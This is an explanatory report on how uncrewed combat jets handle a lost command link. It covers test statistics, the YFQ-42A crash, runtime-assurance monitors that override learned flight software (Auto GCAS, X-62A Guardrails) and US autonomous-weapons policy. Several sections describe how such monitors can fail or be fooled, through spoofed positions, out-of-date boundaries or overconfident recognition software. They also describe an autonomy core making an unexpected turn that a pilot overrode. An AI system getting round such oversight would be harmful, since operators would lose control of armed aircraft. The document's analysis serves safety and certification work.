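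The aircraft was ready on schedule, but its software, which had more than 2.5 million lines of executable code, was ready much later. The hardware-in-the-loop laboratory could become a bottleneck and at times ran around the clock. Verifying fixes also took longer than the team expected, which is a concern for jets whose makers plan frequent updates.

The X-47B team also worked in stages. According to DefenceTalk, it simulated the exchanges between aircraft and carrier with early software, added the real avionics and an operator's station, and then flew the equipment on a King Air, a crewed propeller aircraft. A crewed stand-in is useful for testing link cuts because its pilot can take over, but it is an imperfect copy. Loustaunau and Everson report that the stand-ins sometimes responded differently from the simulation, even in the direction of a command.

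Testers would probably cut the patrol jet's command link over a closed range, with a separate radio ready to end the flight if necessary. They would turn off the command transmitter when the jet was 300 km from base with 40 minutes of fuel, then compare its hold and turn-back point with the predictions. Later flights could add wind, hard turns, coasting navigation and an intermittent link. At least some tests should use a real jammer, because the silence from a switched-off transmitter is easier to handle than jamming.

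The US Navy splits flight testing into developmental and operational tests. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, explains that test pilots first check whether an aircraft meets the contract's measurable requirements. Ordinary crews then judge whether it suits its mission under realistic conditions. Developmental testers would check a link-loss requirement such as "holds within 60 seconds". Operational testers would judge whether the place and height of the hold interfere with the fighter the jet is supposed to help.

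Costello and colleagues studied test data from a UH-1 helicopter whose software chose its own landing sites. The helicopter completed the task under controlled conditions, but lacked a pilot's judgement when it met obstacles, combinations of faults or changes in conditions that its programmers had not anticipated. Costello and colleagues contrasted it with the Navy's certified MQ-8 Fire Scout, which flies to a planned point after losing its link and lands without assessing the site. A jet that holds and returns after losing its link has a task much closer to the Fire Scout's, so existing certification methods should suit it fairly well. One that continued its patrol would be closer to the UH-1, and they found that the Navy had no approved process for certifying an aircraft that responds to unanticipated situations.

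### What a run of successful trials can prove

Suppose testers cut the link 300 times and the jet responds correctly every time. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

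As a rule of thumb, the number of clean trials needed is three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out. Applied to the invented target of one catastrophic failure per million flight hours, this gives:

| How often the jet loses its link | Failures the target allows | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Every hour | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |

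At ten link cuts per flight, 3 million trials would take 300,000 flights. Hardware rigs run in real time, so at ten minutes a trial, one rig would need 57 years and 100 rigs would need about seven months. After a change to the flight software, the programme would have to argue that the old trials still count.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real service. Cutting the link three hundred times at the same height on the same calm afternoon is closer to repeating one trial. Software given identical inputs and timing normally does the same thing each time, so its "failure rate" is the rate at which the jet meets conditions that expose a fault. Under jamming, an opponent partly controls those conditions. An opponent who discovered that the jet mishandles a link restored during a turn could restore it during every turn, and a rate from randomly chosen trials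 would then be of little use for predicting failures.

Trials alone therefore cannot show that an aircraft meets the strictest targets. A more realistic case uses the model checker for the logic, the rig for timing, and a modest number of flights to confirm that the model and the rig resemble the aircraft. Loustaunau and Everson give a small example of the last step, in which measurements from the X-47B's second flight closely matched the simulation.

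### Turning evidence into a limit

NATO's code requires the flight manual to state the link-loss strategy. The manual should also limit the jet to the conditions that the evidence covers. If every analysis and test of the patrol jet assumed a base within 300 km and headwinds of up to 100 km/h, the manual should forbid flights that depend on the strategy beyond those limits. An operator with a good reason to exceed them would need more evidence, or would need another official to accept the risk.

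Operating limits also reduce the number of combinations to consider. Requiring the jet to take off with enough fuel for the whole flight plus its reserve removes the 48 combinations in which it takes off short of fuel. But limits work only if they are enforced, and the operator can't do that once the link is lost. The flight autonomy therefore has to store and enforce the limits that still matter, such as the edge of the approved area.

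### The YFQ-42A crash

Every fallback in a link-loss strategy assumes that the jet can fly. That assumption failed on 6 April 2026, when a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off at about 1 p.m. from a company-owned airport in the California desert, according to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026). Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* (2026), a Polish report, names the airfield as Gray Butte, near Palmdale. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was a total loss.

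After the crash, General Atomics paused YFQ-42A flights but continued ground testing while it investigated with the Air Force. The company's *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". The company changed the software, and technical authorities evaluated and endorsed the changes. A spokesman quoted in Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) said flights resumed on 20 May, though Aviation Week gives 21 May, the day of the company's announcement.

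In June, David Alexander, president of the company's aircraft business, said the fault was in a new autopilot designed for a fighter's hard manoeuvres (Trimble, 2026, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). The company's standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones, while the new one had made about 43 flights. Even 43 flawless flights would have supported only the claim that the failure rate was below about 7% per flight. The standard autopilot's hours could not strengthen that claim because it did a different job.

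Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" system. It takes the desired motion and uses a stored mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, those movements will be wrong too. Suppose the weight in the model was 10% too low. The autopilot would initially command 10% too little lift, and the jet would start to sink at about 1 metre per second squared, losing around 12 m in five seconds unless another part of the system corrected it. That loss hardly matters at 10 km but may be fatal just after take-off. The 10% figure is only an illustration, because neither the company's announcement nor Alexander's interview gives the size of the error or the source of the wrong values.

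The crash is relevant to link loss, though it was not a lost-link event, because the same flight control software is used for returning, holding, diverting and making a controlled descent onto empty ground. Model checking could have verified every line of the link-loss strategy without revealing this fault, since a model of the strategy assumes that the jet banks when commanded. Tests on a hardware rig might also have missed it if the simulator used the same wrong weight as the autopilot.

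The fault was also in the conventional part of the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) reports that the autopilot belongs to the flight autonomy, not the mission autonomy. Keeping learned software out of the flight autonomy still makes sense, but it doesn't make the flight autonomy reliable.

A jet's weight and balance change during flight as it burns fuel and releases weapons. An AIM-120 missile weighs roughly 150 kg, so the table of states above includes whether weapons are on board. By early December 2026, a YFQ-42 had launched one from its internal bay (Singsit 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). A certifier would want link-loss tests with the missile on board, after its release, and with one missile released and another still on board.

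Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter programmes, told Defense One that the response to the crash vindicated a decision to accept risk in testing instead of in operations. This is a fair defence of losing a prototype near a company airfield, but a less convincing reason to move quickly, because the Air Force ordered production aircraft the month after flights resumed, when the new autopilot had flown very little.

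### What is public about current jets

There appears to be no public account of anyone deliberately cutting the command link in flight on the YFQ-42A, the YFQ-44A or Australia's MQ-28. Their makers also haven't published timer settings, fallback routes or the results of link-loss trials on a rig.

The Air Force and its contractors have announced much other testing. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the company's mission software handled "initial operational behaviors" and mid-mission updates, which need a working link, aboard a YFQ-44A in February 2026. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) mentions a data link check before the July missile launch, but that link connected the aircraft to its weapon. *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations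 exercise* (Military Embedded Systems, 2026) reports that the Air Force's operational test centre collected data during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews practised servicing, refuelling, loading and relaunching YFQ-44As. Independent testers have therefore at least begun to observe the jets in conditions resembling service.

Each company's first flights offer a little indirect evidence. Before the YFQ-44A first flew, Anduril said the jet would take off, fly a planned route and land by itself, while people watched from the ground without a stick or throttle (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). A jet that can do this already has most of what it needs to return without a link. General Atomics flew its first flights by remote control, which it said gave better data and reduced risk. Those flights would have tested an automatic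 return only if the link had failed or someone had cut it.

At least one of the two companies has probably tested link loss, since the subject was already routine for the X-47B team in 2012. Keeping the details secret is sensible, because an opponent who knew a jet's timers and holding areas could exploit them. Publishing the number of link cuts, the range of test conditions and the number of failures would reveal much less. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence for these jets comes from a few trials or hundreds.

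## Certified monitors over learned autonomy

Runtime assurance lets a jet use learned software that engineers cannot fully verify. A verified monitor sits between that software and the flight controls, and lets a command through only if a simple, verified backup manoeuvre could still keep the jet within its limits afterwards. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

### The switching condition

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the general scheme. On the patrol jet, it might repeat these steps many times a second:

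1. The mission autonomy proposes an action, such as a new heading.
2. The monitor predicts the jet's state a moment later if it carries out that action.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup, such as a hard turn away from the boundary followed by a holding circle.
4. If the simulated backup stays within every limit, the monitor passes the action on unchanged.
5. If it breaks a limit, the monitor blocks the action and the backup flies the jet.

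The backup can still work at step 5 because the jet's present state passed the same test one cycle earlier.

In symbols, let *x* be the jet's state (its position, height, speed, heading and so on) and A the set of all states within its limits. Let B be a smaller set inside A where the backup can keep the jet indefinitely, such as a holding circle. Write φ(*t*, *x*) for the state the jet reaches after flying the backup for *t* seconds from *x*, and ∈ for "belongs to". The set of recoverable states is then:

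S = { *x* : φ(*t*, *x*) ∈ A for all *t* from 0 to T, and φ(T, *x*) ∈ B }

If *x*′ is the state that the proposed action leads to, the rule is:

**Use the proposed action if *x*′ ∈ S. Otherwise use the backup.**

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) gives a switching rule of the same form. The monitor has to act before the jet leaves S, which happens before it leaves A. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in A because it hasn't hit anything, but it has left S because its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

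A jet can stay in a holding circle only while its fuel lasts, so fuel needs its own limit. The turn-back point in the earlier example is this same condition applied to fuel.

*Certified Control* (2021) describes an earlier use of this idea in the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the older 747's control laws to keep the aircraft within the simpler design's envelope. The approach suits combat jets because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat that work when the mission software changes. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the software being monitored.

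### How close to the boundary

Suppose the patrol jet has lost its link and is flying straight at the edge of its approved area at 250 metres a second. Its backup is a level turn at 4 g, with the wings producing lift equal to four times the jet's weight. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g√(n² − 1)), where V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load factor, here 4. That gives 62,500/(9.81 × 3.87), or about 1,650 m. The jet gets that much closer to the edge before it is flying parallel to it.

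The monitor must also leave room for response time and navigation error. If the monitor and controls take half a second to respond, the jet covers another 125 m. After half an hour without satellite navigation, the jet may also be about 930 m closer to the line than its software calculates. The monitor must therefore act about 2.7 km from the line, or 11 seconds before the jet would cross it.

| Case | Turn | Delay | Navigation error | Monitor must act at |
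|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 g turn, no satellite positions for 30 minutes | 1,650 m | 125 m | 930 m | 2.7 km |
| Same turn, trusted satellite navigation | 1,650 m | 125 m | 5 m | 1.8 km |
| 2 g turn, no satellite positions for 30 minutes | 3,680 m | 125 m | 930 m | 4.7 km |
| 4 g turn, approaching at 30 degrees to the line | 220 m | 60 m | 930 m | 1.2 km |

These distances are minimums. A tailwind of 100 km/h would carry the jet about 300 m further during the 4 g turn. If the autopilot's stored weight were 10% too low, as in the illustration of the YFQ-42A crash, the turn would be nearly 200 m wider. The bound on the navigation error would also be above 930 m.

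The margin takes up a lot of airspace. In an approved block 20 km square, the jet could fly straight at any edge only while inside the central 14.6 km square, which is 53% of the area. It could still use the outer strip by flying at a shallow angle to the edge. A designer can shrink the margin by choosing a harder turn, but a hard turn slows the jet, and the jet must be able to make it with whatever weapons and fuel it is carrying.

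### Ground collision avoidance on crewed fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force put into service on the F-16 in 2014, has a longer public record than any other monitor of this kind on a combat jet. The unverified controller it monitors is the pilot. The software compares the path of a recovery manoeuvre with a stored map of the terrain. It rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g at the last moment when the recovery would still clear the ground.

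In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out less than 3,000 feet (about 900 m) above the ground. The radio was working, but nobody in the student's cockpit could act on the instructor's order.

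Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page has a date, so the counts may come from different times. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service.

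This is good evidence that a small monitor with one simple manoeuvre can protect an aircraft from an unpredictable controller. But two features of the design would cause problems on a jet with no pilot and no command link.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS as well as the terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. A spoofed position would therefore make the monitor check the wrong piece of ground. On an uncrewed jet, the monitor would need the navigation checks described earlier, and it should widen its margins whenever the jet is relying on inertial navigation alone.

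The other is its response to faults. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. That is sensible when a pilot is on board to fly the aircraft. On an uncrewed jet that has lost its link, the same rule would leave the learned software flying with no check. It would be safer if a monitor failure ended the task and started a return under the flight autonomy.

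### The X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the Air Force has modified so that experimental software can fly it, is the main aircraft on which this technique has been used with learned pilots. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, describes it as able to fly live air-to-air engagements under an AI agent's control. Some of its flights supported Air Combat Evolution, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Another team later took no more than six months to train a different kind of neural network to fly the aircraft.

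The newest public results from the X-62A concern the monitor. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report five flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails, which kept a human pilot within limits on altitude, position and g. Its backup was a level 180-degree turn. It blended the two commands gradually instead of switching between them:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

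The weight λ is e^(−βh), where h is the smallest margin on the predicted backup path and β sets how sharply the backup comes in. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the recoverable set, h is zero, so λ is one and the backup has full control. If λ is 0.5 at some margin, it rises to 0.71 when the margin halves.

The pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails turned the jet parallel to a boundary, and for about 25 seconds the pilot commanded hard rolls towards it without crossing it. In another, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then a floor of 18,700 feet. A ten-minute test combined a boundary, a floor and g limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points and kept the jet within the altitude and position limits in every result that Singletary and colleagues present.

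The system also had some faults. The measured g exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the model. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests. A monitor protects only the quantities its designers have listed, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

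The test was hard and the results are encouraging, but they come from only five flights. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that develops such safety systems. The model behind the guarantees treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. A programme would need to repeat the tests in strong winds, with different loads and with false position data.

Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails to supervise AI pilots too, and its mathematics is the same whether a command comes from a person or software, but the pilot in these flights was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related safety filter to a neural network flying a simulated X-62A. The network had learned to fly by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error, and the filter had to supply an evasive manoeuvre when the jet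 headed towards another aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) came from a project that aimed to carry out the first full-scale flight test of such a filter. There appears to be no public result yet from a flight in which a verified monitor overrode a learned agent.

### A standard, and the numbers it leaves open

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for this design, separates the complex function, which engineers cannot verify by ordinary means, from a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses this architecture to describe a system that NASA designed to keep light aircraft from hitting the ground.

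A common architecture gives manufacturers and authorities the same names for the parts and shows which parts need the strongest evidence. An authority would still have to accept the architecture as a method of compliance for a particular jet and decide how reliable each part must be. It is not publicly known whether either CCA follows F3269.

A monitor's benefit depends on how often it fails. The system that Hook and colleagues tested prevented 98.5% of ground collisions in more than 60,000 simulated cases. Suppose a monitor on the patrol jet were equally good, and the learned software alone would break a limit once in every 100 link losses. The monitor would fail to prevent 1.5% of those violations, so the jet would break a limit 1.5 times in every 10,000 link losses. It would narrowly miss the invented target in the previous section, which allowed one failure in 10,000 link losses for a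 jet that loses its link every 100 hours.

However, it would come close with about 300 clean trials of the learned software instead of 30,000. The programme would also need evidence for the monitor.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the software and the monitor fail independently. But both could fail at once if they receive a false position, or if the autopilot, which also flies the backup, uses a wrong weight.

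### Interrupting good manoeuvres

Pilots have long objected that automatic protection interrupts them when they are flying hard and know what they are doing. In combat, an unnecessary pull-up could spoil an attack or expose the aircraft. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that the designers of Auto GCAS took this objection seriously enough to rank avoiding collisions last of their three aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

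To find out what counts as an interruption, the developers had pilots fly at the ground in various dives and banks, and pull up when they were no longer comfortable. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery is acceptable if it starts within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Lyons and colleagues later interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted it. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in the wider research said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

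The relevant measure here is the false-alarm rate, which Lyons and colleagues do not give for the F-16. Supporters of monitors sometimes cite the 98% figure in reply, but it concerns crashes prevented, and a monitor that pulled up constantly would also prevent crashes.

Hook and colleagues measured how often the light-aircraft system would take over without need by running its logic over recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have done so at least once in more than 30% of the flights, which amounts to at least 2,400 interruptions, or about 0.8 per flight hour. Many would have happened near airports, where aircraft fly low on purpose, and the examples include touch-and-go landings and practice for emergencies. Hook and colleagues concluded that this version needed further tuning.

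So the measured rate supports the objection, at least for a monitor not tuned to how the aircraft flies. The F-16 experience suggests that tuning can greatly reduce the problem, since pilots could switch the system off but came to trust it.

For an uncrewed jet at an area boundary, navigation accuracy matters more than how the monitor is tuned. In the worked example, the monitor acted 930 m early to allow for position error. If the jet's estimated position was correct, the monitor acted 3.7 seconds before the turn was necessary, more than twice the limit that F-16 pilots accepted. With trusted satellite navigation, this unnecessary margin almost disappears.

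False alarms matter little on patrol, because there is no pilot on board to annoy and an early turn loses only a little coverage. They would do more harm near the ground or another aircraft. A false alarm might also make a jet returning without a link pull up from its landing approach and go around, using fuel from its ten-minute reserve. Auto GCAS avoids this by not activating during landings, but an uncrewed jet that did the same would need a separate monitor for the approach.

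The designer must also decide when the backup should give control back. Auto GCAS does so as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. NASA's ICAROUS software for drones ignores its mission applications while it resolves a conflict and then resumes the mission, as Dutle and colleagues describe. Under that rule, a jet whose faulty mission software kept steering toward the boundary would turn away and return repeatedly. An operator could notice this and end the task if the link were up, but a jet that has lost its link could instead count the interventions and go home after, say, the third.

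### Greg Search's test flight

Major Greg Search, an Air Force test pilot, described a real intervention in September 2026. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026), he recalls the first live flight of the autonomy core on a collaborative combat aircraft. He does not name the type, but it was very probably the YFQ-42A, which he was the first Air Force pilot to operate. The jet had to hold a given altitude and airspeed and work out for itself which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map.

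The jet made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. He commanded it to fly a pre-planned heading, which reduced the chance of an unexpected turn that might cause a mid-air collision. A specialist in the software was on call throughout. Search does not explain why the turn was inappropriate or how close the jet came to any limit.

Losing the link would affect each part of his rescue differently. The jet could store the pre-planned heading, and the flight autonomy could still fly it. Search's order would not arrive, and the specialist could no longer see or change what the software was doing.

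A monitor could have noticed the bad turn only if engineers had defined "inappropriate" in measurable terms. If the jet had turned towards the edge of its area, a boundary monitor would eventually have caught it, though probably later than Search did. If it had turned the wrong way but stayed well inside the area, it would have passed every boundary and altitude check. Search was worried about a collision, so a separation monitor might have intervened, provided the jet's sensors had detected the other aircraft.

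Search intervened because the team had not expected the turn, before the jet had reached any known limit. A monitor could do the same by comparing each turn with a list of expected ones, but it would then block any good solution nobody had thought of. Search argues, in proposing a new kind of operator manual, that an unexpected action by such software is not necessarily a mistake.

### What a monitor can check

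A monitor can enforce a limit on a quantity if the jet can measure it, predict how it will change and manoeuvre to keep it within bounds. Adolf and colleagues list altitude, speed and location as quantities that monitors can limit on uncrewed aircraft. Some of the properties that matter after a lost link meet these conditions much better than others.

| Property | What the monitor needs | Can it check this without a link? |
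|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Altimeter, terrain map, stored floor and ceiling | Yes |
| Boundary | Position with an error bound, stored map of the area | Yes, with wider margins while coasting |
| Fuel | Fuel gauge, distance home, wind estimate | Yes |
| Separation | Positions and speeds of nearby aircraft | Partly, because it may not detect them all |
| Whether a manoeuvre is tactically sensible | The purpose of the task and the current situation | No |
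| Whether a contact is hostile | The identity and intentions of whoever the sensors have found | No |

Even the easy properties can go out of date. Search describes a patrol area that loses one corner. He writes that a person adjusts easily, but an agent may cut across the missing corner to cover more ground. A monitor with the new boundary would stop it. But if the boundary changed after the link failed, the monitor would keep enforcing the old one, and the jet could fly into the closed corner while passing every check.

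Limits can also conflict. A turn away from the boundary might point the jet at a hill or a friendly fighter. Guardrails handles this by tracking the limit with the smallest margin, but a single backup manoeuvre may not satisfy every limit. A monitor on a combat jet would probably need several backup manoeuvres, and engineers would have to verify each one.

Separation is harder than the table suggests. To stay clear of another aircraft, the jet needs to know that aircraft's position, and in contested airspace many aircraft transmit nothing. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, simulated 729 combinations of error in radar and infrared sensors and found that, past some level of degradation, the sensors' picture is too poor for sound decisions. An opponent could also exploit a separation limit by flying straight at the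 jet until the monitor turned the jet away. Exempting hostile aircraft from the limit would make the monitor depend on software that identifies which aircraft are hostile.

Tactical judgement cannot be written as a limit of this kind, because the same turn can be right or wrong depending on what the fighter is trying to do. Costello notes that a naval flight clearance assumes a qualified pilot, and that the pilot's qualification rests largely on a commanding officer's trust in their judgement. A monitor does not supply that judgement. It can keep the patrol jet inside its area, but the jet could still spend its whole time searching the wrong part of it.

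Identifying a hostile contact raises the same difficulty with more at stake. Engineers could have the monitor reject any identification that the recognition software reports with less than 95% confidence. But that number comes from the unverified software, which can report high confidence in a wrong identification when an aircraft is unlike any in its training data.

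## Weapons after the link is lost

The airworthiness authority gives an uncrewed jet permission to fly, but a commander and an operator decide whether it may attack, under the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a military may use force). A link-loss strategy can therefore let the patrol jet keep patrolling with a missile it no longer has permission to fire. The airworthiness authority still has to consider the missile, because an accidental release would be a safety hazard.

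### The lost-communications clause

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on this subject, classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator selected. An autonomous one can select and engage targets by itself once someone activates it. Most autonomous systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive determines which weapons need this extra review but, as Lawfare points out, does not ban any type of weapon.

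The first version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required engineers to design semi-autonomous weapon systems on unmanned platforms so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the systems would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Because the requirement also covered degraded links, a designer could not avoid it by setting a very long delay before the link was declared lost.

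The clause is no longer in force, because the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the earlier version and has no equivalent sentence. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, both compared the versions in detail without mentioning the deletion. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive and commented only on the most significant changes, so he may have considered the clause redundant.

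The lost-link rule was largely redundant, because the definition of a semi-autonomous system already limits it to targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. Since 2023, such a system has also been exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. A jet designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would have such a mode and so would need approval. Senior officials could approve exceptions under the 2012 version too.

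But the deletion removed a requirement about what a design had to prevent, and the definition doesn't replace it because it depends on what a system is *intended* to do. If a software fault made a jet select a new target after losing its link, the design would have breached the 2012 clause. Under the 2023 version, that fault is a failure, and engineers have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements from such failures to "acceptable levels".

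| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or degraded communications | Explicit design rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, not a class or type of target |
| Autonomous fire to defend an uncrewed vehicle | Senior approval needed | Exempt from senior review if an operator supervises and the target is equipment |
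| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no updated version appears to be public, so the cases below use the 2023 wording. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions. CSIS wants the definition to cover the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The patrol jet, its missile and a distant radar might then count as one weapon system.

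A revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Neither position explains what happens when a jet loses its link, because nobody can then monitor it or take part in its decisions.

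### A target approved just before the link drops

Suppose the operator selects one enemy aircraft and approves an attack, and the link fails three seconds later, before the patrol jet is within range. The jet could still fire under either version of the directive, because a person has selected the target and a semi-autonomous system may track that target and choose when to fire.

Neither version specifies how long the approval lasts. Under the 2023 version, a system that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operator intended must end the engagement or get further input. A jet without a link can't get further input, so it must end the engagement. It can do that only if someone has turned the operator's intention into a time limit and a boundary that the software can check.

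The jet also has to verify that it is still following the same aircraft. A target flying at 250 metres a second that disappears from the jet's sensors for a minute could be anywhere within 15 km of where it was last detected. If the jet then attacks the next aircraft it finds in that area, its software may have selected a new target without anyone intending it to.

If the jet were classed as autonomous, the directive would allow it to select a target again after losing track of the first. The limits on time and area and the law of war would still apply.

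### A new aircraft joins an approved group

The operator could instead approve an attack on a group of four enemy aircraft. The 2023 definition allows this and gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example. It does not allow a semi-autonomous jet to attack every aircraft of a certain model, because a type of target is not a specific group. Scharre considers this the directive's most significant clarification, because confusion over the term had blurred the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

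If a fifth aircraft joins the four the operator selected after the link fails, the definition doesn't specify whether it becomes part of the target group. The word "discrete" suggests that membership is fixed at selection, though a commander could argue that the operator approved the formation, including any aircraft that joins it later. The narrower reading is safer because the operator has never assessed the fifth aircraft, which could be a friendly fighter chasing the other four.

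A designer can follow the narrow reading by storing a separate track for each of the four aircraft. That works until the five aircraft cross paths and the jet can no longer tell them apart. If it then fired at two of the five at random, it would have a 40% chance of firing at the newcomer. The approval should lapse for the whole group once the jet loses track of which aircraft is which, unless it can confidently identify the original four again.

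An autonomous jet could select the fifth aircraft itself, provided the senior review had covered that kind of target. The reviewers would have to be satisfied that the jet's target selection accounted for risks to non-targets, including the friendly fighter.

### A missile already in flight

When fired at long range, an AIM-120 first flies towards the target's predicted position, using inertial sensors and updates from the launching aircraft. Near the target, it switches on its own radar. The updates travel over a different link from the operator's commands, so losing the command link does not necessarily interrupt them.

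The directive treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if its users' tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. However, the directive has no rule on whether a jet that has lost its command link should keep sending updates.

Continuing the updates is usually safer because they help keep the missile on the target that the operator chose. If the updates stop 20 seconds before the missile's radar switches on, a target flying at 250 metres a second can cover 5 km in that time. If the target turns hard, the missile will be searching several kilometres from the right place and may find another aircraft there.

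Guiding a missile already in flight could conflict with the link-loss strategy. If the jet's forward-facing radar supplies the missile's updates, an immediate turn for home would take the target out of the radar's view. The strategy should therefore delay the turn until the missile's radar takes over, unless the jet is about to leave its approved area or reach its turn-back point.

The jet's classification matters little if the missile stays on the chosen target, but it matters more if the missile loses that target. A missile designed to look for a replacement would be selecting targets, so it would need approval as an autonomous weapon. There appears to be no public information on whether an operator could cancel an AIM-120 after a CCA has launched it, even with a working link.

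### An attacker closing on the jet

A semi-autonomous jet that has lost its link may not shoot at an attacking enemy fighter unless an operator had already selected that fighter as a target. The 2012 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 exempted some automatic defences from senior review, but only those protecting crewed platforms and installations.

The 2023 version added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, which includes aircraft. An analyst quoted by Breaking Defense said this made armed ground robots easier to develop. Scharre notes that this exemption, unlike the one for defending crewed platforms, isn't limited to urgent or massed attacks.

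An operator-supervised weapon is designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". The directive lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes of failure. Together, the definitions suggest that a self-defence mode that keeps firing after the link is lost doesn't qualify for the exemption. A manufacturer could reply that the jet's design provides supervision whenever the link works, but that is a weak argument for an aircraft whose designers expect an opponent to jam it.

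Without the exemption, the jet would need full senior review as an autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary of defence can waive that review when there is an urgent military need, and since 2023 any one of the responsible officials can request the waiver.

The jet can also defend itself without attacking anything, by turning away or releasing decoys. The directive exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and the 2012 version gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. So a jet could probably jam the attacker's radar without senior review.

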